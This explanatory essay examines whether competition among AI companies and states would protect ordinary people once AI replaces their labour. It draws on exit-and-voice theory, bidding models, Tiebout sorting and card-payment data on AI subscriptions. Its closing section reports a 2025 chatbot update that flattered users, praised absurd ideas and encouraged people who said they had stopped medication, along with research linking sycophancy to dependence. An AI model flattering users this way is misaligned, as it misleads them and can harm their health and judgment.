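# Competition Among AI Companies and States for Ordinary People

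## What do rival companies and states compete for, and why does it matter to citizens?

Companies compete for customers and workers. States compete for residents, investment, skilled migrants and standing in the world. This competition matters to citizens because a customer who can go to another shop, or a worker who can take another job, usually gets better terms than one who can't. Most people matter to companies and governments largely because of the work they do and the taxes they pay on it. Labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people, could remove the need for that work. It is unclear whether companies and states would then keep competing for the people who used to do it.

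### Exit, voice and leverage

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman introduced the usual terms for what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave for another one, which he called exit, or try to change it from within by complaining, voting or protesting, which he called voice. A driver who thinks her carmaker sells dangerous cars uses exit when she buys a different make, and voice when she joins other owners to press the company for safer cars.

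The famous case for a country is East Germany in 1989, where citizens fled to West Germany in large numbers (exit) while growing crowds demonstrated in the major cities (voice). Together these brought down the communist regime. Hirschman had mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives, because people who leave are no longer around to complain, which may suit the officials who remain. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) acknowledged that events in East Germany were more complicated. Some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to leave. Others shouted "we're staying here", which activists in Leipzig later told him meant, among other things, "you won't get rid of us".

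Neither response does much good without leverage, which is the ability to make a company or government treat you better because it would lose something if you refused, left or resisted. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned this idea into a small game that separates two easily confused things.

A government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, for example by raising her taxes. She can accept the loss, for a payoff of 0; leave, for a payoff of E; or complain, which reduces her payoff by c. If she complains, the government either gives the benefit back or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides again whether to stay or leave. If she stays, she is worth L to the government, because she votes for it, lends it legitimacy or keeps investing in the economy.

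To solve the game, start at the end:

- If E is zero or less, she will stay whatever happens. A government that ignores her gets 1 + L, and one that gives in gets only L, so it ignores her.
- If E is above zero, she will leave once the government ignores her. Ignoring her is then worth 1 and giving in is worth L, so the government gives in only if L is greater than 1.

So she needs both a credible way out (E > 0) and a government that values keeping her more than what it took from her (L > 1). Clark and colleagues call such a government dependent on her.

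To see why this matters for AI, suppose E is 0.3, c is 0.2 and L is 1.5. The citizen complains, gets her benefit back and ends up with 0.8. If L is instead 0.5 and nothing else changes, complaining is pointless, so she leaves and ends up with 0.3. She is as free to leave as before, but she is much worse off. Her position may get worse still, since the 0.3 presumably reflects what another country would offer her, and it would also fall if people have become less useful there.

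In their game, Clark and colleagues assume that citizens who want the same thing have already organised, which is often the hard part in real politics. They also define exit very broadly, so that voting against the incumbent and moving money out of reach of a tax both count. Their result that voice is powerless without exit is therefore less bleak than it sounds, because a voter who can switch parties has an exit without moving away. Being stuck can also get people organised. If a dictator raises the price of water fivefold, everybody has the same grievance and nobody can avoid it alone. Voice therefore probably counts for somewhat more in real politics than it does in the game.

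### The intelligence curse

In terms of that game, the worry about AI concerns L. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful actors (states, corporations and other large organisations with a lot of resources) look after people out of self-interest rather than kindness. They do it because people bring a return, usually as taxes or profits, and because people affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or by posing a credible threat. Labour-replacing AI removes the first of these reasons.

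A government funded by income tax has a selfish reason to build schools, since educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If its money comes from companies that run on AI, schools are just an expense. *The Intelligence Curse* gives a reasonable answer to the common objection that parents will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but whoever controls the money would no longer gain anything by paying for them.

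The argument also rests on a reading of history. States have come to treat their people far better over the past few centuries, and Drago and Laine suggest three causes: the moral and political ideas of the Enlightenment, growing wealth and technology, and the benefits to states of having free, prosperous and educated people. AI should add a great deal to wealth, but its effect on ideas is uncertain. They expect the third cause to disappear, and they think people underrate how much it has contributed. Its contribution is hard to measure because all three causes arrived more or less together.

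Their comparison is with the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxing its people's work. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) uses a stricter definition, in which the income must also come from abroad and only a few people take part in generating it, while the majority merely distribute or use it. The second condition fits an AI economy very well. The first may not fit, because a country with large AI companies might collect much of its money from business done at home. But Beblawi insisted on foreign income because rent from inside a country needs a productive class to pay it, as a landlord needs tenants who grow something. With labour-replacing AI, other automated companies could pay that rent, so the comparison still holds if the requirement of foreign income is dropped.

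*The Intelligence Curse* also offers a rough way to tell how far the curse has progressed. Drago and Laine say it is taking hold when taxes on AI companies and their business customers supply a share of state revenue like that of oil in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD states, a club of mostly rich countries. The share is a decent measure of how little a state depends on its workers but a poor measure of how it treats them, because Norway treats its workers well and oil states in general differ enormously in this respect.

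None of this has happened yet, and most people still have the leverage that comes from work, but the technology is moving quickly. When Drago and Laine wrote, the length of tasks that AI could complete was doubling every seven months. The best models solved 4.4% of a set of real-world coding problems in 2023 and 49% by the beginning of 2025, and they have improved a good deal since.

### What companies and states want from people

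People have more to offer than work. The table below lists the main things they can offer each kind of bidder. A bidder is any company or state that could gain by attracting a given person.

| Bidder | What it wants | What labour-replacing AI does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Work | Removes it |
| Company | Payments | Removes those that people make out of wages; others continue |
| Company | Attention | Leaves it, though advertisers pay little to reach people with no money |
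| Company | Data | Leaves it, at least while AI systems still learn from what people write and do |
| State | Taxes | Removes taxes on wages and shrinks taxes on spending |
| State | Work | Removes it, including most of the civil service |
| State | Soldiers | Removes the need for them if machines can fight |
| State | Votes | Leaves them, wherever elections still decide who governs |
| State | Acquiescence | Leaves it, but may make it cheaper to enforce |
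| State | Prestige | Leaves it |

Employers compete for workers, which has brought people more than wages. Silicon Valley firms have offered their engineers stock options, free gourmet meals and a laundry service. *The Intelligence Curse* points out that the laundry service isn't expected to multiply revenue, but it might stop an engineer from leaving for a competitor. Work also gives people a weak veto over large projects. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, and anyone running a project that large has to persuade the workforce that it is good, or at least acceptable. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, predicts that AI workforces will remove the need to persuade people.

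Payments are the most awkward entry in the table, because people without jobs could in principle remain good customers. A shop earns as much from a customer spending a state pension as from one spending a salary. But few people own enough to live on, so if wages disappear, most people's spending will depend on what their government chooses to give them. Companies' interest in them would then depend on the state's interest in them. Nothing in economics guarantees that the final buyers will be ordinary households, and Drago and Laine expect most consumer businesses to fade as their customers run out of money, leaving companies to sell land, energy, computing power and robots to each other, to states and to the very rich.

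Apart from work and taxes, what a state wants from its citizens mostly falls under the second of Drago and Laine's reasons, holding on to power. Much depends on this reason because AI doesn't remove it directly, though AI could still weaken it. 80,000 Hours note that strikes and uprisings lose their force once people have no valuable labour to withhold and no means of matching an automated army. Better surveillance would help a government spot unrest early, and cheap autonomous drones would help suppress it. Votes keep more of their power, as long as the elections are real and the winners can control the companies that pay most of the tax.

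Competition for attention, data and prestige gives companies and governments some reason to care what people think of them, but how much this benefits citizens is harder to judge. A government may want happy, healthy citizens because they make it look good abroad. It seems doubtful that this motive would ever be strong enough to make a government fund something as expensive as a school system. But it is unclear how much schools and hospitals will cost in a highly automated economy, and if they cost very little, a weak motive can be enough.

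### The hopeful reply

Optimists argue that companies and states will still want people as users, residents and supporters even when nobody needs their work. As long as several companies and several states want them, each has to treat them about as well as its rivals would. On this view, a greedy company loses its users to a rival, and if a government neglects its people, they leave or withdraw their consent.

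Even 80,000 Hours, which is worried about AI, lists continued commercial competition as one thing that could keep power spread out, because it would give consumers access to better and better AI models and might even out differences in ability between people.

Drago and Laine disagree with optimists about what rival companies and states would compete for, not about whether there will be rivals. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they predict a multipolar world, with several powerful actors and none able to dictate to the rest, mostly because they think the physical side of the economy will slow everything down. Some people instead expect one company or country to pull decisively ahead, in which case competition couldn't protect ordinary people. But Drago and Laine expect the curse even if there are many rivals. Competition protects people when companies want their custom, but if companies have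 no use for them, adding more companies makes no difference.

The answer also depends on whose business companies and states are competing for. "Ordinary people" here means people without rare talent or large wealth. Companies and states already court people who have either, often without being asked. Sweden's Wallenberg family controlled about 40% of the country's stock market, and even Social Democratic cabinets kept taxes on invested capital low, knowing that the money could go abroad. AI that replaces labour would leave that leverage intact and quite possibly strengthen it. Rare talent is less secure, since Drago and Laine expect AI to eventually overtake even star researchers and gifted founders, who would then be in the same position as everyone else. An ordinary person in such an economy can still buy things (if she has an income), use a service, vote, move abroad or make trouble.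 The hopeful reply holds only if companies or states find at least some of this worth competing for.

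## Why would rivalry force the powerful to offer good terms?

Rivalry forces companies and states to offer good terms when each of them wants people and people can go elsewhere. Among the optimists who expect this to continue after most human work has lost its value, some want ordinary people to get a good deal, and others mainly want to stop anyone from ruling the world.

### Balance of power and good terms

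The argument starts from the claim that no company or state will get far enough ahead to dictate to everyone else. AI progress may come from thousands of firms that buy services from each other, so that a breakthrough at one soon helps the rest. Rivals also unite against a leader, as players often do in strategy games, and a leader that could beat any one of them may well lose to three together. A world with several powers could therefore last a long time, unless one company's AI improves itself so quickly that the others have no time to form a coalition.

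*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds projects in secure AI and neurotechnology, does not argue that rival powers would compete for people. It is mostly about the dangers of having a single centre of power. It warns that whoever controls the centre could fix their own values in place for good, that ruthless people would fight their way to the top, and that one accident or deception could bring everything down. The essay also links rule from a single centre to totalitarianism in the past, and divided power to human flourishing. That link is weaker evidence than it looks, because the states that flourished under divided power also needed their people's work. The essay concludes only that a world of many powers deserves more study than it gets.

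A broader balance of power, with rival firms, rival branches of government, and neither business nor government able to rule the other, is a good defence against tyranny. But it too gives the powerful no reason to compete for ordinary people. Eighteenth-century Europe had a balance of power among its states, yet many of its people were serfs.

In another version of the argument, rivalry does lead to good terms, but for owners. On this view, an AI system that serves its owner faithfully is a piece of capital, so whatever it earns goes to the owner. A less faithful system keeps some of its earnings, which amounts to a wage. Since running more copies is cheap, competition between AI systems should push that wage towards zero. People should also spread their capital over many legal systems, so that no single government or breakdown can take all of it. Each legal system would then have to protect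 property or lose the capital.

A simple calculation shows how well this could go. Suppose people own everything at the start, total wealth grows by a factor *K*, and AI systems capture a share *a* of the growth rate. People then own a fraction *K^(−a)* of all wealth. If the economy grows a thousandfold and *a* is 10%, they still own about half and are about 500 times richer than before. If *a* is 30%, they own about 13%.

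These figures are for people as a whole, and someone who owns nothing would still own nothing after a thousandfold boom. Competition might even make her worse off, because capital that can move to escape seizure can also move to escape taxes. Proponents of this version see that as an advantage, because they expect redistribution to take money mostly from rich people and often to pass it to AI systems as payment for services.

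The claim that companies and states would court ordinary people needs a separate argument, and a simple bidding model shows what that argument would have to include.

### The bidding model

Suppose a person is worth v a year to a rival company or state, after the cost of serving her. The rival would offer her up to v to get her. Her switching cost, c, is what she loses in money, time, data or ties by leaving, with any one-time loss spread over the years she expects to stay with the rival. The best terms she could get by leaving, which economists call her outside option, are then v − c. Her present company or state must offer her at least that much to keep her, and if v − c is below zero, it need not offer her anything.

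| Her situation | v | c | Rivals | Least she must get to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable, with a rival | $30,000 | $4,000 | 1 | $26,000 |
| Valuable, with no rival | $30,000 | $4,000 | 0 | Nothing |
| Hardly wanted | $2,000 | $4,000 | 10 | Nothing |
| A burden | −$5,000 | $4,000 | 10 | Nothing, and everyone would like her to go elsewhere |

If a worker is worth $30,000 both to her company and to a rival, and she would lose $4,000 by switching, her company has to pay her about $26,000 to keep her. Without the rival, she would be just as productive, but the company would no longer have to share any of the $30,000 with her. It might still pay her something to stop her from slacking or causing trouble, but that pay would come from her leverage inside the company ("voice") rather than from competition.

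The third row matters most for AI. Ten companies or states would take her, but none would pay more than $2,000 for her, and moving costs twice that. A hundred rivals would bid the same $2,000. Her present state could make her almost $2,000 a year worse off before she would gain by leaving. Even if moving were free, she would get only $2,000.

When v is negative, rivalry works against her. Each bidder is best off if a rival ends up with her, so bidders turn away newcomers like her and let their service get worse in the hope that she will leave. A health insurer that must charge everyone the same premium has this incentive with ill people. More competition makes this worse, because an insurer that keeps its ill customers happy has higher costs than those that drive them away.

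Competition therefore helps a person receive the value she provides, but it does not create that value. In Clark and colleagues' game, AI that replaces labour would probably lower both her payoff from leaving (E) and her value to her own government (L).

The number of rivals matters a little more than it appears to in the table. If her present company could afford only $10,000, a lone rival could win her with slightly over $14,000, enough to cover the move and beat what she has now. Two keen rivals would bid each other up to $30,000. Further rivals would mostly protect her against consolidation, meaning a fall in the number of independent bidders through merger, collusion, conquest or one actor's runaway lead.

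### Four conditions

Competition protects someone only if four conditions hold:

- **A rival bidder.** Some other company or state has to be willing and able to take her.
- **A way out.** She has to be able to leave, and the rival has to be able to let her in, at a cost well below what the rival would offer. A closed border makes c infinite.
- **A reason to be wanted.** She has to be worth something to the rival after the costs of serving her, and more than it costs her to move.
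- **An offer that lasts after the move.** The rival has to go on treating her well once she has arrived.

A surplus of one doesn't make up for a lack of another, as the example of the person with ten rivals and a v of $2,000 shows. The need for a lasting offer is easy to miss because the table assumes that whoever promises $30,000 a year will pay it every year. But companies in markets with switching costs often attract customers with a bargain and give them worse terms later.

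Suppose someone is choosing her first company, which she will need for two years. By the second year, leaving would cost her $4,000, so the company can cut her terms from $30,000 to $26,000. All the companies competing for her can foresee this, and each wants to be the one that gains from it, so they bid her first-year terms up to $34,000. She gets $60,000 over the two years, which is exactly what she is worth. In this simplest case, she loses nothing from the later cut because she received the money in advance.

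Rivalry in real markets rarely guarantees good terms. A company that pays a large welcome bonus attracts people who take the bonus and leave, so it may spend the money on advertising instead, which doesn't benefit its customers. It can also keep its price the same while letting quality fall, which is hard to prevent by contract.

The trouble is worse with states. Most people were born into their country and never chose it, so they can suffer the squeeze without ever having had the bargain. Someone's value may also collapse after she has moved. If labour-replacing AI cuts v to $2,000 at the end of the first year, the least she must get in the second year falls from $26,000 to nothing. The welcome bonus would make up for this only if the bidders had foreseen it and she had saved the bonus. To keep good terms after that, she needs some protection besides the bidding, such as an enforceable contract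 or a vote.

### When leavers protect stayers

Many people will never leave, however bad their terms get, but they can still benefit from competition if companies have to treat them the same as people who might leave. *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a classic model of this by the economist Hal Varian, in which several identical sellers offer the same product. Some buyers compare prices and go to the cheapest seller, while the rest choose a seller at random.

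Suppose a product costs nothing to make and everyone would pay up to $100 for it. Every seller charges $100 if no buyers compare prices, and the price falls to zero if they all do. If only some do, no single price is stable, because a seller can always gain by slightly undercutting the others or by charging $100 and selling only to buyers who don't compare. So sellers vary their prices, and they charge less on average when more people compare, which also lowers the price for buyers who don't. With two sellers, buyers who don't compare pay about $81 on average if 20% of all buyers compare, $55 if half do, and $27 if 80% do.

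This works only as long as sellers can't tell captive customers from those who compare prices. Armstrong and Vickers (2018), in *Discriminating Against Captive Customers*, show that when sellers can, captive customers pay the full monopoly price and everyone else pays cost. In the example where 80% compare, the captives' price rises from $27 to $100 and the comparers' price falls from about $18 to zero. The average payment is $20 either way, so personalised pricing shifts the whole bill onto the people who can't or won't leave.

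Personalised prices sometimes benefit customers as a group. Armstrong and Vickers show that customers lose overall when the two sellers have similar numbers of captives, at least if people buy less as prices rise. But customers usually gain when the sellers are very unequal, because a large seller with many captives has little reason to compete if it must charge everyone the same price. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, found that personalised pricing benefits consumers in markets where nearly everybody buys and harms them where many people go without. Consumers can also be worse off when only some firms have the data to personalise than when all or none do. However, these results are for consumers as a whole, and captives can do very badly even when consumers gain on average.

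British home and motor insurers, for example, used to raise the price for loyal customers at each renewal, a practice known as price walking. When the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, confirmed a ban in 2021, it reported that six million loyal policyholders would have saved £1.2 billion in 2018, or £200 each, had they paid the average price for their risk. Most of the firms had built complex pricing systems to work out who was least likely to switch, in effect estimating each customer's c.

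Since January 2022, insurers have had to offer renewing customers a price no higher than a new customer would pay. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), written for the regulator, found that the gap between what existing and new home insurance customers paid fell from £95.38 to £49.17. New customers' prices rose, as the theory predicts, because existing customers were no longer paying for their discounts.

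The effect on average prices was much smaller. Chan and colleagues estimate that the reforms made motor insurance £6.63 cheaper per policy, and they found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices. High inflation makes the estimates rough, and their range for the total saving in motor insurance over ten years is £163 million to £3.0 billion. The ban seems to have changed how the total bill is split among customers more than it changed the total itself, which is roughly consistent with the model with two similar sellers.

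Uniform terms have some odd side effects. In the model Armstrong describes, extra sellers can actually hurt the people who don't compare. If 80% of buyers compare and the number of sellers rises from two to four, the average price for everybody else goes up from $27 to about $45. Each seller now has a smaller chance of winning the comparers, so it concentrates on its captives. (More people may then start comparing, which can undo the damage.)

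Protecting the captives can backfire too. Suppose comparing prices takes $5 worth of effort. About 95% of buyers would then do it, and buyers would end up about $10 out of pocket on average, though an unlucky few would pay close to $100. If the government capped the price at $25, the possible savings would no longer justify the effort, so nobody would compare prices and everyone would pay $25.

Laws offer everyone much the same terms. If an engineer would emigrate were the courts to become corrupt, her government has a reason to keep them honest, and a farmer who would never leave gets the same courts. Once the government can offer the engineer a private tax deal or a special visa, it can keep her without doing anything for him. Sweden's low taxes on invested capital were a bargain of this kind, because they did little for people with no capital. Even general laws help the farmer only where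 he and the engineer want the same things. If labour-replacing AI leaves the very rich as the only people states are afraid to lose, everyone else could probably count on sound property law and safe streets, but not on good state schools, which the rich don't need.

### Towns that compete for residents

The standard model of governments competing for residents is about American suburbs. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) asked how a government could learn which public services people want. Asking them doesn't work well, since anyone who admits to wanting a park may have to pay for it. Tiebout argued that people show which services they want by where they move, just as shoppers show which goods they want by what they buy. A family with children picks a town with good schools, and a golfer may prefer one with a municipal course.

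Tiebout made seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely and will go to the town that suits them best.
2. They know what each town spends and charges, and they act on the differences.
3. There are many towns to choose from.
4. Jobs don't restrict where people live. They may all be living on dividends.
5. What one town does has no effect on its neighbours.
6. Every package of services has an ideal number of residents, at which the cost per head is lowest, because something such as land is in fixed supply.
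7. Towns below their ideal size try to attract residents, towns above it try to lose them, and towns at the ideal size try to stay there.

Tiebout's model meets all four conditions. Its many towns are the rival bidders, people can leave because they move freely and know what each town offers, and a town below its ideal size has a reason to want more residents. The offers last because Tiebout held each town's taxes and services fixed. Towns fill up if their package happens to suit enough people, without trying to please anyone. Everyone in a town gets the same package, so people who stay share whatever attracts the movers.

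Tiebout admitted that real people are neither perfectly informed nor perfectly mobile, but they may not need to be. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* applies the point about leavers and stayers to towns: a minority of informed movers who shop around can put enough pressure on local governments to benefit everybody. Its survey of over 500 households suggests that such a minority may exist.

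Tiebout's model is harder to apply to countries than to suburbs. He meant it for local governments and thought it applied with less force to American states. Someone who dislikes her suburb can move ten miles and keep her friends, her language and her right to vote, but she may lose all of them if she emigrates. There are also far fewer countries than suburbs, and most don't let people in just because they want to come.

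The assumption that everyone lives on dividends looks like the least realistic of the seven, and it also makes the model interesting for a world where AI replaces labour. Tiebout needed it so that nobody would have to live near a particular job. Competition between towns therefore doesn't depend on anyone's work, and it could in principle continue after wages have disappeared.

But people can live on dividends only if they own something. A town below its ideal size wants newcomers because they share the cost of its schools and roads, which they can do only if they have money to pay taxes. A newcomer with no income would take up a school place and contribute nothing, so her v is negative and the town would prefer that she live elsewhere. If her only income is a payment from her present government that stops when she leaves, other places will see her the same way, even if she lives comfortably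 on it at home.

Owners aren't always welcome either. In Tiebout's example, a seaside town has an ideal population of 13,000, who together need 500 yards of beach. The town has only 600 yards, so it couldn't fit twice as many people. Once it is full, it can use zoning laws and quiet agreements among estate agents to keep its population from growing. A rich family that arrives too late has to settle for its second choice, but it will find other towns that want its taxes, whereas a family with nothing may not find any town that wants it.

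## How hard do AI companies have to work to keep their users?

AI companies currently have to work fairly hard to keep their paying users. A subscriber can switch in a few minutes to a similar product at a similar price, so this market comes close to meeting two of the four conditions, a rival bidder and a way out. But most users pay nothing, and it is much less clear what a company loses when one of them leaves.

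### Who pays and who leaves

The best evidence on switching comes from card payments. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) searched American credit and debit card records for payments to OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). The records ran from January 2021 to April 2026 and covered 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions. Many people have several cards, and a subscription on a card outside the data would look like no subscription. To reduce this problem, the main analysis kept only the months in which a person made at least 20 transactions (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). That left 82 million consumers.

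In April 2026, 2.9% of them paid for at least one of the four companies' services, and nearly all of those were on plans costing $30 a month or less. Depending on the company, only 20% to 45% of customers were still paying for its service a year later. Switching rose when a company released a major new model. Many people paid for more than one service at a time, but this became less common as each service became more capable.

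Subscribers who leave an AI company don't necessarily go to a rival. *Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026), a news summary of the research, reports that 77% of OpenAI's first-time subscribers were still paying after one month, 55% after six months and about 45% after a year. Netflix and Spotify kept about 70% of their subscribers for a year in the same data. About 42% of OpenAI's first-year losses came in the first month, which looks more like people trying the paid version and going back to the free one than switching to a rival.

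Egan and colleagues also built a model of demand, partly to understand why people pay for two services. A customer with both ChatGPT and Claude may simply like AI a lot, in which case the companies are competing for her money, or she may find the two more useful together, in which case each company benefits from the other. Following the same people over time helps distinguish these explanations, because a lasting taste for AI affects what a person buys every month, while competition between the services shows up when she adds one and drops the other. Their results suggest that people differ a lot in how much they want AI but much less in which company's AI they want, and that they increasingly treat the services as substitutes.

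Users are also very sensitive to price. Faisal gives an estimate that a 10% price rise would reduce demand by 46%. If that holds for one company acting alone, a company that raised its subscription from $20 to $22 would lose nearly half its customers and about 41% of its subscription revenue. Under the standard formula for a profit-maximising price, it should charge only about $4 more for a $20 plan than it spends serving each subscriber. These numbers come from a model rather than an actual price rise, but if they are roughly right, companies have little room to raise prices.

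Egan and colleagues conclude that consumers will probably capture a large share of the value of these services, as long as no company gets far ahead in quality. That condition matters a great deal. Customers care about how good a model is, so a company with a clearly better one could charge for it, and the payments data end before OpenAI released GPT-6. The data also leave out free users and employers' accounts, and may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores. Someone who moved her payment from a card to an app store might then look like a lost customer. (One of the researchers, Vincent Yao, is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the data. Yao states that Fiserv did not direct the study, and it has no obvious stake in which chatbot people buy.)

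### Are subscriptions getting stickier?

In April, the American bank PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026) described AI subscriptions as "getting stickier". Subscribing households had paid for an average of 6.7 months in a row, up from 4.9 months in March 2024. PNC had put the average at 7.5 months two months earlier, so the exact figure seems somewhat unreliable, but both editions found a clear rise since 2024. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* covered the finding under the words "Not a lot of churn".

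The two findings can both be true, because PNC measured how long current subscribers had been paying so far, while Egan and colleagues measured how many of a company's customers remained after a year. Suppose 10% of subscribers quit every month. After a year, 28% of them remain, which is well within Egan and colleagues' range. If the number of subscribers also grows by 150% a year, roughly the growth PNC saw, newcomers always make up a large part of the total, and the average subscriber has been paying for 6.0 months. If growth slows to 100% a year, that average rises to 6.6 months, even though people quit at the same rate.

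PNC found that growth had slowed from its peak, so this effect could explain at least part of the extra retention. PNC's measure also appears to count any AI subscription, so a household that switched from ChatGPT to Claude without a gap would count as a loyal subscriber even though OpenAI had lost a customer.

Some subscribers may stay longer just because they forgot to cancel, though PNC took longer subscriptions as a sign that people find the services valuable. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, tested for this by looking at what happens when a subscriber's payment card is replaced. The subscriber then has to actively choose to stay by entering the new card details, or lose the service. For the ten services in the study, cancellations were much higher in months when cards were replaced than in other months. They estimate that this inertia roughly doubles sellers'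 revenue on average, for a given set of initial subscribers.

A company doesn't need to please customers who aren't paying attention, so inertia reduces customers' leverage even when leaving is easy. Inertia probably helps AI companies less than it helps Netflix, given how many AI subscribers leave. But some of the people an AI company retains no longer want the service, so its retention rate overstates how many customers it has satisfied. Companies can also make leaving harder, for example by connecting an assistant to a person's email and photos. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes Google doing this with Gemini.

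### Market shares and what users gain

Market shares have moved quickly, as one would expect if customers can switch easily. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's share of daily AI app users in the United States fell from about 69% in January 2025 to about 45% in January 2026, while Gemini and Grok gained. In Britain, the University of Warwick's *UK’s AI subscription surge* reports that ChatGPT's share of consumer spending on AI subscriptions fell from 74% in December 2025 to 53% in July 2026, and Claude's rose from 7% to 29%.

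ChatGPT's position looks much stronger when measured by paying customers. In Egan and colleagues' data, 2.4% of American consumers paid OpenAI in April 2026, which is over 80% of those who paid for any of the four. Only 0.5% paid Anthropic. According to The New Consumer (2026), Claude has far fewer paying users than ChatGPT but each of them spends much more, which helps explain why spending looks different. *Anthropic subscriptions overtake OpenAI in the UK, fresh data suggests* (Hunt, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had moved ahead in Britain, which is hard to reconcile with the Warwick figures unless the two count different things.

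Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examined revenue, the volume of text that models process, downloads and web traffic, and concluded that data covering the whole market in comparable units are hard to get. A user's leverage depends less on a company's market share than on whether she has a good alternative. Even a company with 80% of paying customers has to be careful if most of them would leave over a two-dollar price rise.

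The rivalry may be milder among people who don't pay. A University of Maryland study of seven AI assistants used app-store data from May 2023 to December 2025. It found that the whole category tended to grow around big product launches, with little sign that the leading apps took users from each other. The card data do show switching around launches. The results likely differ because a free user can install a second app without giving up the first, while a subscriber who wants to save $20 has to drop one. A free user who adds a rival's app is still a mild threat, since switching later becomes easier.

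Users have benefited a lot from this competition so far. CCIA (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, says that prices are plunging and that market leaders keep being overtaken. The group has an interest in showing that its members face competition, but the market shares above support its claim about leaders being overtaken. Brian LeBlanc, an economist at PNC, is more sceptical about the low prices. He told CBS News that "we're living in a time where it's cheapest to use these services". Companies fighting for market share may be offering a bargain now to charge more later.

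Economists have tried to measure how much users value AI by asking how much money they would want to give it up. *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Collis and Brynjolfsson, 2025) found that American users would want an average of $98 to go without generative AI for a month. Across about 82 million adult users, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the figure at $172 billion a year by early 2026. These answers are noisy, and someone who uses AI to keep up with her colleagues might be happy to give it up if they all did too.

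These estimates measure how much users would lose without any AI, not how much power they have over AI companies. If ChatGPT and Claude are close substitutes, someone who leaves one for the other loses very little, which gives her leverage. The $98 is closer to what a single company could demand from her if its rivals disappeared.

### Have users changed what companies do?

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT's menu, including GPT-4o, which many users liked for being warm and chatty. Users complained, and some wrote about losing a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

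This was a quick win for users with paid plans, but OpenAI did not restore the model for free users. Then in January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in two weeks, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Those users were presumably very attached to it, but there were too few of them to matter to OpenAI. They also had no rival to switch to, because no other company could offer GPT-4o.

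At the end of February 2026, the US government moved to cut Anthropic off after it refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the military's classified networks. Many users thought OpenAI was taking advantage of a rival that had acted on principle, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged them to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

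The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US removals of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled from one day to the next. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. QuitGPT's organisers claimed more than 1.5 million participants, but that count included people who had only signed a pledge or shared a message. A few days later, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI kept the contract but added a provision that its systems would not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans.

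It is hard to say how much of this was due to users. Employees of OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter in support of Anthropic's limits, and an AI company can't easily replace its researchers, which gives them the kind of leverage that labour-replacing AI threatens to remove. Politicians and the press were also paying attention. The effect on OpenAI's business is just as hard to isolate. Faisal reports that Anthropic's share of paying consumers tripled between January and April 2026, after the release of Claude 4.6, but the protest and a large Anthropic advertising campaign took place in the same months. Some of the new customers may have come for Anthropic's principles and others for the better model.

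Still, the protest was easy for users to join. Someone who objected to the contract could delete one app, install another and carry on much as before. Boycotts usually fail because people have to give up something they want. Close substitutes reduce that sacrifice, so competition can strengthen users' voice as well as their ability to leave, at least when a rival has taken a visibly different position on the issue. If every large AI company had signed the same contract, users would have had no obvious alternative.

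### When competing for users hurts them

Companies compete by giving people what they choose, which isn't always good for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused it to flatter users excessively. It praised absurd business ideas and encouraged some users who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days.

During training, developers reward a model for answers that score well by some measure. OpenAI said it had added a new measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the measure that had been keeping flattery in check. It also said that a few expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and the company went ahead.

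So OpenAI released a worse product partly because it had listened to its users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found the same problem in experiments. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trains its model to disagree with users when it should may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

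Users also got the update withdrawn, so competition does seem to correct its own mistakes when they are as crude as this flattery, which people noticed and mocked within hours. A model that agreed with its users slightly too often would be much harder to spot, and might just seem nicer than its rivals. Some of the people who fought for the return of GPT-4o a few months later were defending the same warmth that had gone too far in April. Competition can therefore reward faults that people enjoy, even though it punishes those they can see and dislike when they choose a product.

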